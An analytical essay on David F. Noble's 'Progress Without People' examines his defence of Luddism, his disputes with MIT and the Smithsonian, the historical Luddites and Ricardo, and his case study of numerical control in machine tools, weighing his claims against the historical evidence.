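# David F. Noble's Progress Without People and his defense of Luddism

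## What is Progress Without People, and why did Noble write it?

*Progress Without People* is a collection of essays, talks and testimony by David F. Noble (1945–2010), an American historian of technology. Most of the pieces date from 1982 to 1986. Noble argues that employers have used automation and computers since the Second World War to take skill, control and jobs away from workers, and that workers have resisted little because they believe technological progress is unstoppable and good for everyone. He wanted workers to give up that belief and refuse machines that harm them, as the English Luddites had done in the 1810s.

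The Luddites were textile workers who broke machines in organised raids, chiefly from 1811 to 1816, under the name of a mythical leader, Ned Ludd. *The Fourth Industrial Revolution and the Ghosts of Ned Ludd*, an article in the history magazine Origins, describes him as a legendary saboteur whom later generations reduced to a symbol of kneejerk hostility to any new device. That is the usual sense of "Luddite" today. Noble uses "Luddism" more narrowly, to mean deliberate resistance to particular machines that harm the people who work with them.

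Noble calls the automation and computerization of work after 1945 the second industrial revolution. The point of production is the place where people do the work, such as a shop floor, a dock or an office. By the ideology of progress he means the belief that technology advances by itself, that nobody can stop it and that everyone benefits in the end. Noble (1995), in *Progress without People*, splits this belief into two halves on page 6. The first treats the present as determined by the past, because each machine seems to follow by necessity from the last. The second puts the future ahead of the present by accepting today's losses for the sake of later gains. He thought both halves lead people to stop asking what a machine is doing to them now.

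### A historian who studied his employers

Noble trained at the University of Rochester under the historian and social critic Christopher Lasch and wrote his dissertation on American engineers and social reform. It became *America by Design* (1977), a book about how corporations came to direct engineering and applied science in the United States. Misa (2011), a former student of Noble's, recalls in the memorial *David F. Noble* that the book drew unusual attention. Alfred Chandler, a leading historian of American business, praised its research but complained that Noble had generalised from a few science-based industries to the whole economy and had failed to separate what a technology requires to run from what capitalism requires. The second complaint also matters for *Progress Without People*. If a machine causes some loss of craft skill no matter who owns it, workers can win back only part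 of what they lose by fighting the owner's choices.

Noble was an assistant professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) from the late 1970s. There he studied numerical control, a way of running machine tools from coded instructions that were usually prepared away from the shop floor. MIT engineers had pioneered the technique for the Air Force, so his history of automation, *Forces of Production* (1984), was also a history of his own employer. He also publicly attacked MIT's business ties, including its arrangement with the Whitehead Institute, a private biotechnology centre that used MIT staff and facilities and kept the commercial rights to discoveries. He and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader founded the National Coalition for Universities in the Public Interest.

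Ervin, Franklin and Goodman report in *Date Lines*, a 1987 column in the magazine The Progressive, that an interdepartmental committee at MIT unanimously agreed in 1983 to offer Noble tenure, but members of his own department voted later that year to deny it. Noble sued for $1.5 million, charging that the university had fired him for his left-wing views and his criticism of MIT. The university denied that politics played a part, and its president, Paul Gray, maintained that the review had followed the usual procedures in every respect.

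The motive for the department's vote is harder to establish. Noble relied on court depositions. In one, the MIT economist Michael Piore remarked that writing about MIT as Noble did was "like studying your mother or your father". Noble also reported that colleagues had called him a "vulgar Marxist" and a Luddite. Piore's remark is good evidence that Noble's choice of subject made at least one colleague uneasy, but it does not explain why a majority of the department voted as it did. Even Noam Chomsky, an MIT linguist and critic of the institution, cautioned that political motives in tenure cases are extremely hard to prove.

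Noble was sure that his machine-tool book was one of the reasons MIT had fired him, and he said so in *Automation Madness*, Shorrock and Selvaggio's (1984) interview with him for the magazine Multinational Monitor. According to the author's note in the 1995 edition, his lawsuit forced the documents into the open, and the American Historical Association condemned MIT on the basis of them. That is his side's account of the outcome. The other evidence supports the claim that a unanimous recommendation was reversed after years in which he had made enemies at MIT.

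### The exhibit that never opened

In 1983 the Smithsonian's National Museum of American History in Washington hired Noble as its curator for industrial automation. He planned an exhibit called "Automation Madness: Boys and Their Toys". Bachmann's *In Search of an Exhibit that Never Came to Be* reconstructs the plan from a 65-page script and Noble's papers.

R2-D2 and C-3PO, the Star Wars robots, would have greeted visitors at the entrance to the exhibition. Noble then meant to argue that men had long built automata because they wished to create life without women, and that managers had brought in automatic machinery mainly to control workers. To support the argument about control, he had artifacts from the milling machine that MIT developed in 1952, which was controlled by punched tape instead of by a machinist. He also wanted to use designs from the 1950s that would have left planning to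 the operator to show that none of this had been inevitable. The last case was to hold an "Enoch's hammer", the kind of sledgehammer Luddites used to smash shearing frames.

His superiors accepted the proposal in January 1984 and scheduled the opening for July. In early June they cancelled the exhibit, and Noble learned of this from a memo to everyone who had worked on it. He suspected that they disliked his message and feared it would anger Lucasfilm, the company behind Star Wars, with which they hoped to make a merchandise deal. Roger Kennedy, the museum's director, wrote that "ideology has nothing whatever to do with this matter" and accused Noble of insubordination, disruption and absence without leave. Kennedy and two colleagues said that Noble had cancelled the exhibit himself, in a rage, after they proposed a slight change to the opening date.

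Bachmann found a more mundane possible cause in the files. The museum had calculated that the robots would draw crowds large enough to require extra guards, which doubled the projected budget, and Lucasfilm would not let the gift shop profit from their likeness. He leaves the cause open, which seems right. Money alone could have stopped the exhibit. The bluntness of Noble's proposal also counts somewhat against the censorship story. In it he described automation as a "morally blind yet socially sanctioned compulsion" to degrade work and eliminate workers, so his managers knew roughly what they were getting from the start, though they may still have lost their nerve as the opening approached.

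The archive and the book give different accounts of how Noble's job ended. Bachmann writes that Noble felt pressured to resign and did so in September 1984. The author's note in *Progress Without People* says he was fired and adds that the Smithsonian sent the hammer back to England.

Noble next taught at Drexel University in Philadelphia, where he had tenure, and in 1991 moved to York University in Toronto. He was still teaching there when he died on 27 December 2010, as York University's *Passings* records.

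### How the book came together

The oldest part of *Progress Without People* is a three-part article Noble wrote for the spring, summer and fall 1983 issues of *democracy*, a quarterly edited by the political theorist Sheldon Wolin. Noble and his former teacher Lasch both sat on its editorial board, according to the masthead of *democracy* (1981). Shorrock and Selvaggio give the series title as "In Defense of Luddism", which is now the title of chapter 1. Later scholars have cited the same articles as "Present Tense Technology", which is close to the title of chapter 3.

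| Chapter | Title in the 1995 edition | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | In Defence of Luddism | *democracy*, 1983 |
| 2 | The Machinery Question Revisited | *democracy*, 1983 |
| 3 | Present-Tense Technology | *democracy*, 1983 |
| 4 | Automatic Technological Progress | Talks to labour audiences, 1982–1986 |
| 5 | A Second Look at Social Progress | Talks to labour audiences, 1982–1986 |
| 6 | The Hearings on Industrial Policy: A Statement | Testimony to a US House subcommittee, July 1983 |
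| 7 | The Religion of Technology: The Myth of a Masculine Millennium | Later essay |

Noble gave the talks in Canada, Europe, Japan and the United States. He put them in a second part named "Automation Madness" after the lost exhibit. Chapter 7 takes up one of the exhibit's themes, the masculine dream behind the machines, and traces faith in technological salvation to religion. He was turning it into a separate book when the 1995 edition appeared.

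These origins explain much of the book's tone. Noble was speaking to people he hoped to move, often trade unionists in the middle of a dispute, and he put things as strongly as he could. Chapter 1 begins, "There is a war on, but only one side is armed." To make his case, he draws on the research into machine tools that he presents in detail in *Forces of Production*.

Six appendices reproduce documents, including Lord Byron's 1812 speech against the death penalty for machine-breaking, a text by Karl Marx against the Luddites and a "Technology Bill of Rights" from the International Association of Machinists, an American union. Another is a letter of August 1949 from Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Wiener told Walter Reuther, president of the United Auto Workers, that computing machines would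 lead to "the factory without employees", and that under the existing industrial order the resulting unemployment could "only be disastrous". He had refused to advise a corporation on such machines, and he offered to back the union whether it chose to help make them or to suppress the idea. Reuther telegraphed that he would like to meet.

Wiener guessed that the crisis would come in ten to twenty years. It did not come that soon, at least in Canada, where unemployment averaged 5.1 per cent in the 1960s by Noble's own figures. The letter still supports Noble's argument because it proves that an expert warned a union leader at the very start.

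*Progress Without People* came out twice. Charles H. Kerr of Chicago published the 1993 edition, subtitled "In Defense of Luddism", with an introduction by Stan Weir, a longshoreman and labour activist (Noble, 1993). Kerr advertises the book as a "polemic against the machine", which is a poor description because Noble insists in chapter 1 that the Luddites had nothing against machinery as such. He also rejected the label "anti-technology" for himself.

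Between the Lines, a Toronto press, published the second edition in 1995 with a new subtitle, "New Technology, Unemployment, and the Message of Resistance". Noble had lived in Canada for several years by then, and in his new introduction he addresses Canadian readers about the "information highway", as the coming computer networks were then called. He quotes an advertising supplement in which telephone and cable companies warned that anyone who stayed off the highway would never reach their "ultimate destination", and he replies that for a growing number of people the destination was the dole.

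His evidence there is mostly Canada's average official unemployment rate by decade: 2.7 per cent in the 1940s, 4.2 in the 1950s, 5.1 in the 1960s, 6.7 in the 1970s, 9.3 in the 1980s and about 11 in the first years of the 1990s. He also cites an economist at the Canadian Manufacturers' Association who estimated in 1993 that new technology had eliminated 200,000 manufacturing jobs in four years. Unemployment did rise over these decades, but that is weak evidence that computers were the cause. Noble dismisses the business cycle in one sentence, though the first figure covers a war economy short of labour and the last covers a recession. Unemployment was also already climbing in the 1950s, when few workplaces had a computer.

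### The early 1980s

Noble wrote the core of the book at a bad time for unions. Unemployment in the United States reached 10.8 per cent at the end of 1982, the highest rate since the 1930s. Manufacturers were closing plants, and unions that had won better contracts for decades began to give up pay and benefits to save jobs, as the auto workers did at General Motors and Ford that year. Computer-controlled equipment was arriving in the same factories. Noble saw the disruption as an opening for organised opposition, and in the 1994 preface he called it "a rare but now lost opportunity".

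Noble explained why he saw an opening when he spoke to Shorrock and Selvaggio in his Smithsonian office in February 1984. In earlier decades, he said, each trade had fought its own form of automation alone. Oil workers fought computerized refineries, printers fought teletypesetting, and dockers fought containers. Now machine shops and supermarkets used the same kind of screen, so workers in different industries and countries had a common problem for the first time and might act together. He imagined workers at General Electric's big plants joining across union lines to refuse a few of the most damaging systems.

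He saw the unions doing much less than that. General Electric, he told his interviewers, had announced plans to eliminate half its workforce, and its unions had responded with half-hearted negotiations. The Machinists had lost half their members while drafting their bill of rights. He gave no source for either figure, and recession and imports were also cutting union membership. Norway, which many American unionists admired for its agreements on new technology, had disappointed him too. When he visited a plant there in 1977, the workers were enthusiastic. When he returned some years later, the plant was full of new equipment, and the workers assured him that they were strong enough to control staffing. A mass layoff followed about a week later. This was only one plant, and he did not establish that the equipment caused the layoff, but the episode helped persuade him that such agreements mostly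 made it easier for companies to bring in the machines.

When the interviewers asked about the label "neo-Luddite", Noble said he did not use it for himself because the word had come to mean lunatic, whereas the Luddites had been rational and effective. He added that the British army had needed about 15 years to put them down, which is a large exaggeration, since the raids mostly took place within five. He then discussed the Washington Post press operators who wrecked the newspaper's presses in 1975. An official at the Post had told him that a jury would probably have treated them even more gently than the settlement did. Noble took this as a sign of wide public sympathy for such acts, but one official's guess about a jury is weak evidence for that.

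### "Why the lack of resistance this time?"

Noble wrote *Progress Without People* to try to explain why hardly anyone was fighting the second industrial revolution, a question he raises on page xiii. The first industrial revolution ruined large numbers of people, and they fought back so hard that their struggle eventually produced trade unions and social legislation. In his view, the second was doing comparable damage and undoing those gains.

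Fear was part of his answer, but the larger part was a set of inherited ideas, including the ideology of progress and the belief that competitiveness guarantees prosperity. He claimed that defenders of industry had invented some of these ideas around the time of the first industrial revolution to disarm opposition. He associated the belief about competitiveness with the economist David Ricardo. On Noble's reading, Ricardo granted that machinery brought misery to workers, but held that those who resisted it would lose all their jobs to more advanced competitors instead of some of them to machines. Noble thought this argument no longer held. A firm of Ricardo's day stayed in its country, so workers there might eventually benefit from its success. A multinational takes the gains from new machinery and then moves production to cheaper labour: "first the company retools, then it relocates." This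 mobility is also a problem for Noble's own case, since a company that can leave so easily can also leave a workforce that refuses its machines. Noble replied that resistance could hamper that mobility.

In chapter 1, Noble also accuses union officials, left-wing politicians and intellectuals on his own side of taking over the question of technology from people at the point of production, who knew from daily experience what the machines were doing. Having cut themselves off from that knowledge, he argues, these "friends of labour" fell back on the same abstract faith in progress as the employers.

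Noble overstates the lack of resistance he sets out to explain. In the introduction he writes that there is "no open resistance in the age of automation", yet he had himself described the fights of the printers, the dockers and the Washington Post press operators, and in chapter 1 he credits people at the point of production with seeing the danger first and responding to it. His wording in the preface, a lack of "full-scale labour resistance", is more defensible. The question then is why scattered fights never grew into a movement backed by the unions, and Noble looked for the answer in the years when he believed such a movement had formed.

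## Why did Noble think the Luddites acted rationally?

Noble went back to the Luddites because he believed that they, unlike his own contemporaries, had been able to judge a machine by what it was doing to them at the time and act on that judgement. He called this seeing technology "in the present tense". In chapter 1 he argues that their behaviour was sane, and that later generations thought it mad only because they had learned to believe in progress.

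The risings began in 1811 among the framework knitters of Nottinghamshire, who made stockings and lace on hand-worked frames, mostly at home. Over the next year or so the risings spread to Yorkshire, where croppers attacked machines for finishing woollen cloth, and to Lancashire, where weavers attacked steam-powered looms. Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime in 1812, and in January 1813 the government put more than 60 men on trial at York.

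On pages 7 and 8 Noble says these men opposed unemployment, lower wages, new systems of payment, the loss of skilled work, shoddier goods and factory discipline, rather than machinery as such. They attacked machines that employers were using to impose these things. He takes this view from social historians, among them Eric Hobsbawm, whose essay *The machine breakers* (1952) supplies much of the evidence for it. Workers distinguished between machines, which people who hated all machinery would not have done. In the Lancashire riots of 1778–80, a generation before the Luddites, crowds spared spinning jennies with 24 spindles or fewer and destroyed the bigger ones, which were suitable only for factories. Printers gave little trouble over power presses after 1815 because the presses did not threaten their position.

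Hobsbawm goes further than Noble on Nottinghamshire. He concludes that the East Midlands raids of 1811–12 were not directed against new machinery at all, since the knitters broke old frames as well as new ones to force concessions over wages. Lord Byron, who visited the county during the raids, thought improved frames had thrown men out of work, so the point is open to dispute. If Hobsbawm is right, the original Luddites were not technophobes, but they are also an awkward model for people who want to resist new technology, because they were mostly fighting pay cuts.

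Noble also places the risings in a "postwar" depression, but Britain was still fighting Napoleon in 1811 and 1812. Byron told the House of Lords that goods were rotting in warehouses because nobody could export them. The war would have caused some of the distress even without the machines.

### Bargaining or mobilisation?

Historians who agree that the Luddites were rational disagree about why they smashed frames. Hobsbawm called it "collective bargaining by riot". Knitters worked in scattered villages without strike funds, so ordinary strikes were hard to sustain, but strikebreakers couldn't work on wrecked frames. He quotes an 1814 letter in which the town clerk of Nottingham explained that workers at the firm of J. and George Ray could hurt it by withdrawing their work, because most of them owned their frames. Most other firms controlled their knitters by renting frames to them, so destroying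 the frames was probably the most effective weapon against those firms.

Noble prefers the view Geoffrey Bernstein set out in an unpublished 1981 paper. Bernstein suspected that the social historians still revered technological progress and had played down the machine-breaking to make the Luddites look reasonable. He argued that machine-breaking built the movement by giving people with different grievances, in different trades and counties, a shared activity and a mythical leader, and by making them feel stronger than they were. As evidence, Noble notes that both friends and enemies treated machine-breaking as the movement's hallmark. George Beaumont, a writer who pitied the workers but opposed the destruction, observed that the phrase "I have a good mind to Ned Ludd it" needed little explanation.

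Hobsbawm and Bernstein disagree less than Noble suggests. Hobsbawm thought that wrecking and riot were the basis of the early labour movement's power, and that they helped keep workers together as well as frighten employers. The disagreement is over whether there was a single movement. Hobsbawm held that officials had lumped together several kinds of machine-breaking that were mostly independent of each other, while Bernstein's argument requires a movement that crossed trades and regions. A catchphrase and a shared signature on threatening letters prove that the name spread, but not that Nottingham knitters and Yorkshire croppers had a common strategy. Noble concedes on page 10 that the thin evidence makes conjecture inevitable, and his own conjecture suited his politics, since he hoped that resistance to computers would unite workers across industries in the same way.

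### What the weavers proposed

Noble uses the handloom weavers of Lancashire to show that workers had their own ideas about machinery. He draws on Maxine Berg's *The Machinery Question and the Making of Political Economy* (1980), the history he relies on most. In 1834 the weavers of Bolton declared that the chief advantage of power looms lay in closer management control and the prevention of embezzlement, "and not in the reduced cost of production". They proposed a tax on power looms, along with other protective laws. J. H. Sadler proposed a pendulum hand-loom on their behalf, designed to preserve their skills and jobs and keep them out of the factories.

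Noble argues that employers chose the power loom for political reasons, and that their investment then made it economical. If they had put the same money into a machine like Sadler's, he argues, that machine might have become economical instead.

The weavers' claim about costs fits the early years of the century much better than 1834. The economists Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, cite figures showing that the first power looms were hardly faster than a handloom. By the mid-1820s they were up to seven and a half times as fast, and a boy minding two of them could do as much as fifteen cottage weavers. Noble gives no output figure for Sadler's loom, so his account doesn't show whether investment could have closed such a gap. Hobsbawm partly supports him, having found that new machines were rarely an obvious bargain at first. But he thought most employers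 bought them defensively, fearing that a competitor would bankrupt them, which is a different motive from wanting to control workers.

Noble also treats two groups as one. After describing the proposals of the 1830s, he writes that "the weavers" did not rely on formal tactics alone, and gives the Nottingham raids of 1811–12 as his example. But those raiders were knitters in another part of the country, acting some twenty years before the proposals. Although the Bolton declaration is good evidence that working people could think clearly about machinery, we can infer little from it about what the frame-breakers thought.

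### What machine-breaking won

On page 9 Noble writes that workers destroyed over a thousand "mills" around Nottingham in 1811 and 1812, but he almost certainly means stocking frames. In the speech Noble quotes in chapter 3, Byron refers to frames throughout and says that men had broken forty of them in one evening. The difference matters because a frame was one knitter's machine, whereas a cotton mill could employ hundreds of people.

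Noble also exaggerates the length of the fight. On page 36 he says the insurrection took the British army "decades to quell completely", longer than the 15 years he gave his interviewers in 1984. Hobsbawm writes of the "rapid defeat of Luddism", although he notes that the 12,000 troops sent against it outnumbered the army Wellington took to the Iberian Peninsula in 1808. Noble could arrive at decades only by counting later outbreaks such as the Swing riots of 1830, in which farm labourers destroyed threshing machines that took away their winter work.

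His claim that resistance bought time is stronger, though the best examples come from outside the Luddite years. In 1802 the cloth finishers of Wiltshire delayed the machines that threatened them, apparently until the war ended. After 1830 threshing machines did not return on anything like the old scale. Hobsbawm accepts both examples, but he cannot say how much of the delay the workers caused, because many employers also disliked the machines. In 1830, for example, some farmers left their threshing machines out for the crowd to break. Hobsbawm also considers it obvious that machine-breaking could not stop industrial capitalism as a whole.

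Noble relies on historians such as E. P. Thompson for the claim that the struggle awakened workers politically. Thompson's *The Making of the English Working Class* describes that class as "present at its own making". The history of the handloom weavers gives this claim some support. Their anger over wages fed the demand for parliamentary reform that brought perhaps 60,000 people to a meeting in Manchester in 1819, which the authorities broke up by force in an attack known as the Peterloo Massacre. But it is hard to separate the effect of machine-breaking from the effects of hunger, high prices and a Parliament that ignored petitions.

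### How the question left the workplace

Noble next explains how people came to see the Luddites as fools. The protests had made the suffering visible, so the defenders of industry had to explain it. Political economists said it was necessary for general prosperity. Enthusiasts for machinery went further and presented the factory as perfectly rational, which made workers who smashed machines look insane. Charles Babbage, who designed an early computer, wrote in 1832 that his book on manufactures applied the principles of his calculating engine to the factory. Andrew Ure, a Scottish chemist, imagined the factory as one vast automaton controlled by the steam engine.

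Ure also provides Noble's best evidence. In a passage that Noble reprints as an appendix, Ure says mill owners asked an engineer to build a self-acting spinning machine because their skilled spinners kept going on strike. He concluded that "the refractory hand of labor will always be taught docility" once capital has science on its side. Ure was praising the machine, so he had no reason to invent a motive that workers would resent.

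In Noble's account, labour's own champions came next. Political radicals told workers that their real enemies were rent, taxes and profit. The Owenites, followers of the socialist mill owner Robert Owen, expected machinery to ruin capitalism through overproduction and then provide plenty for everyone. In 1837 their newspaper published a hymn of praise to the steam engine. Friedrich Engels understood why workers hated machines but thought the movement had outgrown sabotage. Karl Marx wrote that workers had needed time and experience to distinguish machinery from "its employment by capital". Like employers, who promised future prosperity, socialists promised a future revolution and expected workers to accept machines in the meantime.

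Marx's remark looks unfair given the evidence from 1778–80, when the crowds that spared small jennies had already made the distinction he says workers had to learn. But Noble is also unfair to Marx when he attributes to him the view that opposing machines was counter-revolutionary. In the passage Noble reprints, Marx calls the Luddites inexperienced and blames them for giving the government a pretext for repression.

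Noble also insists, without offering evidence, that failure was not why labour's leaders gave up machine-breaking. They had more practical reasons than he allows. The state had hanged people for it, and unions later found another policy, which Hobsbawm describes. They tried to "capture" new machines for workers on union pay and conditions, sporadically after the 1840s and widely after the mid-1890s.

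### Ricardo changes his mind

Ricardo matters to Noble's case because he admitted that the workers' objection to machinery had merit. In a chapter added to the 1821 edition of his *Principles*, he wrote that replacing human labour with machinery "is often very injurious" to labourers. He had wrongly assumed that whenever a society's net income (profits and rents) rose, its gross income (the whole product, including the part that supports the workers) would rise too.

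In Ricardo's example, a capitalist has £20,000 and spends £13,000 of it employing workers, who produce £15,000 worth of food and other necessaries a year. One year he has half of them build a machine instead. He ends the year with a machine worth £7,500 and £7,500 worth of necessaries. After taking his usual profit of £2,000, he has £5,500 left to employ people. He is as rich as before, but he can employ less than half as much labor.

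Ricardo still opposed restrictions on machinery because, according to Noble, he thought capital would leave England for competitors who used the machines. Noble comments that this gave workers a choice between being shot and being hanged.

Noble gets the timing wrong. In his introduction, he describes Ricardo as sympathising with machine-breakers "in the midst of the Luddite uprising". But in his essay on profits, which the *Editor's Intro to Principles of Political Economy* dates to February 1815, Ricardo took it as settled that better machinery raised real wages. In 1817 he rejected the contrary argument when the writer John Barton made it to him. As late as 1819 he told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour.

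Acemoglu and Johnson think the misery of the handloom weavers probably changed his mind, since he joined a parliamentary committee on the poor laws in 1819, but they acknowledge that nobody has found the decisive moment. A later brief from the MIT Stone Center (2026) presents the link as fact, which their evidence doesn't justify. If Acemoglu and Johnson are right, the weavers' poverty and protests persuaded him some years after the main raids.

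### A belief older than the Luddites

On page 7 Noble says the Luddites could not have believed in technological progress, because others invented the idea afterwards "to try to prevent their recurrence". Evidence in his own book contradicts him. In February 1812 Byron spoke ironically of workmen too ignorant to rejoice at "improvements in arts so beneficial to mankind". The irony would only work if his listeners had heard people say such things in earnest. Ricardo's opinion of 1815 also dates from the Luddite years, and Hobsbawm finds that the British state favoured profitable machinery over workers' livelihoods from about 1660.

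In chapter 7, Noble traces the belief back a thousand years. In the ninth century, the scholar Johannes Scotus Erigena described the practical arts as a link with God and a means to salvation. Monks came to hope that craft knowledge would restore the powers Adam had lost in the Fall. Francis Bacon made it the purpose of science to recover Adam's dominion over nature, and the early members of the Royal Society and then the Freemasons passed this hope on to the first professional engineers. In the orthodox reading of Genesis, only Adam was made in God's image, so women had no lost perfection to recover. Noble therefore calls the whole tradition a masculine dream.

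Noble found that some space engineers, geneticists and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) still held the dream in the 1990s. Some AI researchers talked of downloading minds into machines and of machine-based immortality. Daniel Crevier, an AI researcher and historian of the field, argued that AI was compatible with the Christian resurrection of the soul. Noble concluded that these researchers wanted to escape from toil and the body. His quotations are striking, but he picked them from enthusiasts, and they cannot explain why a factory manager with no interest in immortality would buy a computer.

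Chapters 1 and 7 can be reconciled, though Noble does not do it. Educated people had hoped for centuries that the arts would redeem mankind, and by 1812 some were already using that hope to dismiss workers' complaints. The workers' own leaders seem to have come under its influence only after the Luddites. That is enough for Noble's argument about unions, but the hope is too old to have been invented to defeat the Luddites.

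### Did machinery make workers poorer?

The best wage figures come from the cotton industry. They bear on the weavers who joined the Lancashire raids, and much less on the knitters of Nottingham. Acemoglu and Johnson give these weekly earnings in old pence, of which 240 made a pound:

| | 1806 | 1820 |
|---|---|---|
| Handloom weavers' earnings | 240d | 99d |
| Factory workers' earnings | 121d | 124d |
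| Average for the industry | 200d | 108d |
| Number of handloom weavers | 184,000 | 240,000 |
| Number of factory workers | 90,000 | 126,000 |

In the fastest-growing industry in Britain, handloom weavers lost more than half of their real income in fourteen years, and factory workers lost about a tenth.

Acemoglu and Johnson attribute much of the collapse in handloom weavers' pay to the power loom, but by their own figures Britain had only about 2,400 power looms in 1813 and 14,150 in 1820, against 240,000 handloom weavers. So few looms can hardly explain most of a fall that had begun by about 1800. Weaving was easy to learn, and people kept entering the trade while pay dropped. The power loom probably did the most harm after 1820, when the number of looms rose to at least 100,000 by 1833.

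For the economy as a whole, Acemoglu and Johnson find that real wages hardly rose until the 1820s and grew steadily only from the mid or late 1830s. Other estimates are higher. The economic historian Gregory Clark's figures imply a rise of 40 per cent between 1770 and 1833, while Kelly and colleagues estimate 8 to 13 per cent from farm wages. Even Clark's figure is only about half a per cent a year, so a weaver aged 30 in 1806 could not expect the general rise in wages to help him in time.

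Critics of the Luddites reply that machines lower prices, so people buy more and employers hire again, in the same industry or elsewhere. Their best example is cotton spinning. Crowds smashed the big jennies in the riots of 1779, but the disaster they feared mostly did not happen. Displaced spinners soon found work because cheap machine-spun yarn created a boom in weaving.

In 1830 the economist Nassau Senior, in *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages*, argued that machinery could lower the general rate of wages in only two cases. One was Ricardo's, in which building the machine takes labour away from making goods for workers. In the other, the machine itself uses up more of the workers' goods than it produces. Even if Senior was right about the general rate, a Lancashire weaver could also have been right that machinery would lower wages in weaving, the trade he was defending.

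Noble says that workers were defending their freedom as well as their wages, and the evidence from handloom weavers supports him well. Thompson, whom Acemoglu and Johnson quote, described families who worked around the loom, ate together at times they chose, and talked and sang as they worked. He wrote that weavers resisted the factories "until poverty broke down all defences". By 1820 factory jobs paid more than handloom weaving, yet hundreds of thousands of weavers stayed at their looms. Some were protecting their independence, and many had nowhere else to go because the factories were not hiring fast enough.

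Acemoglu and Johnson conclude that automation raises pay only if it creates new tasks for people or enough hiring in related work, and if workers have the power to claim a share of the gains. Most British workers in 1820 had neither the vote nor the legal right to bargain together.

The two economists apply the same test to AI, which could raise average output while replacing some workers and subjecting others to closer surveillance. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative adds that workers would need political and bargaining power even if AI created new tasks for them. Knowable Magazine reports that the economists recommend government intervention, new policies and retraining. They share much of Noble's diagnosis but don't recommend that anyone refuse the machines. They also believe that people can choose whether a technology replaces workers or gives them new things to do. Noble had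 tried to prove that this choice existed in the automation of American machine tools, the case he knew best.

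## Did Noble show that automation is a choice that workers pay for?

In chapter 4 of *Progress Without People*, Noble describes a belief that he thinks almost everyone holds without examining it, that machines evolve much as species do. Engineers compare all possible designs and keep the best. Businessmen then reject any that are unprofitable, and the market bankrupts businessmen who choose badly. Noble calls these stages the technical "screen" and the economic "screen". If they worked as people suppose, any machine in wide use would be the best one available, and a worker who objected to it would be objecting to efficiency.

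Noble thought both screens were faulty. He believed employers automated largely because they wanted control over their workers, because the military paid for much of it, and because engineers and managers loved automatic machines. Machines could therefore spread even when something cheaper would have done the job.

### Who chooses the machines?

Engineers can hardly compare all the possible designs if they talk only to managers. Noble taught a group of graduate engineers at MIT who studied the dangers of carrying liquefied natural gas by truck through New England. They consulted shippers, trucking companies and regulators, but it did not occur to them to ask the drivers, whose two unions had offices in the city. He later spent months reading the papers of MIT's machine-tool project and found no sign that its engineers had ever contacted a machinist.

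Noble's best evidence about businessmen comes from the economist Michael Piore. In the 1960s Piore surveyed about sixty New England factories and spoke to the people who decided what equipment to buy. In theory they should have bought a machine only when it cost less than the labour it replaced. Noble reports that they also bought machines that cost more, and sometimes fudged the figures to justify it. Most of them were engineers, and Piore concluded that they were biased towards machinery.

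Noble saw similar things himself. In one shop, managers had justified a new machine by listing jobs that involved metal castings, although the machine could work only on sheet metal. He also found that companies almost never checked whether a machine had delivered the promised savings.

This is good evidence that firms bought machines carelessly, but weaker evidence that they wanted to control workers, since an engineer who just likes machines would behave the same way. To separate the two motives, Noble needed a case in which managers could choose between a machine that left control with workers and one that took it away.

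### Two ways to make a tape

Noble's case study was machine tools, which cut metal into parts. Traditionally, a skilled machinist read the drawing of a part and guided the tool by hand. After the Second World War, engineers tried to automate these machines without losing their ability to make many different parts. They needed a tape to carry the instructions for each part, and there were two main ways to make one.

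In record-playback, a machinist made the first part while the machine recorded its movements on tape. The machine then replayed the tape to make copies. In numerical control, a programmer worked out every movement from the drawing and coded it as numbers, usually in an office. In *Forces of Production*, first published in 1984, Noble (2011) compares record-playback to a player piano that reproduces a pianist's performance, and numerical control to the Jacquard loom, whose punched cards came from a pattern drawn on graph paper.

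Two General Electric engineers, Lowell Holmes and Lawrence Peaslee, demonstrated record-playback at Schenectady, New York, in 1947. Their system was accurate to a thousandth of an inch, about the same as the copying machines then on sale. John Diebold of the Harvard Business School thought record-playback was a very good way to automate short production runs, even in job shops, which are small firms that make parts to order. But General Electric stopped promoting it after 1949, when the company accepted a multimillion-dollar order for numerical control equipment.

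Numerical control started with John Parsons, a Michigan manufacturer who had an idea for a fairly simple machine. He persuaded the Air Force to pay for its development because it could make complicated aircraft parts, and he brought in MIT to help with the motors. By 1951 MIT's engineers had forced him out and were working directly for the Air Force on a much more ambitious system. They demonstrated it in 1952, but three years later hardly any company would risk its own money on one. The Air Force then created a market by paying for the first generation of machines, along with their software, installation and training. Parsons sold his patents to Bendix Aviation for $1 million plus royalties, which he had to share with MIT, its engineers and others.

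Noble told this story to Congress in testimony reprinted as chapter 6. Forecasters in the early 1950s expected 80 per cent of American machine tools to be numerically controlled within thirty years. Noble put the actual figure at under 3 per cent.

That figure supports his claim that military money rather than commercial demand got numerical control started. It exaggerates the failure somewhat, because machine tools last for decades and one automatic machine can do the work of several old ones. It also weakens another part of Noble's argument, because if so few machines were numerically controlled by 1982, they can't have caused much of the unemployment or lost pay of the previous thirty years.

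### Was record-playback good enough?

Record-playback had faults, which Noble sets out more fully in *Forces of Production* than in the later book. The machine introduced small errors while recording and more while replaying. It could not yet record at one speed and replay at a higher one, and the engineers had trouble stopping and restarting a recording without losing synchronization. It could also make only shapes that a machinist could already make, which ruled out some of those the Air Force wanted.

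Noble replies that numerical control had comparable problems at first, and that it took years of public money to fix them. He also estimates that machinists could already do more than 90 per cent of metalworking jobs. This is a fair reply for small shops. It doesn't prove that record-playback would have become cheap and reliable with the same support, since nobody gave it that support.

Some of the people involved said openly that they wanted control. Earl Troup of General Electric told Noble that record-playback left the machinist in control of the machine, while numerical control gave that control to management, "and why shouldn't we have control over it?" Steel managers had already asked the company for equipment that would stop workers from setting their own pace. But Holmes remembered that many customers were simply afraid of an unfinished electronic system. General Electric also showed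 record-playback mainly to companies that built machine tools, which were reluctant to make their existing designs obsolete, so many of the shops that might have wanted it never heard of it.

Record-playback was also less favourable to workers than *Progress Without People* suggests. The book presents the inventors as men who wanted to build machines for machinists, but in *Forces of Production* Noble acknowledges that they also hoped to save on skilled labour. One good machinist would make the tape, and lower-paid workers would load and unload the machines that replayed it. A union might have kept control of the tapes, but many machinists could still have lost their jobs.

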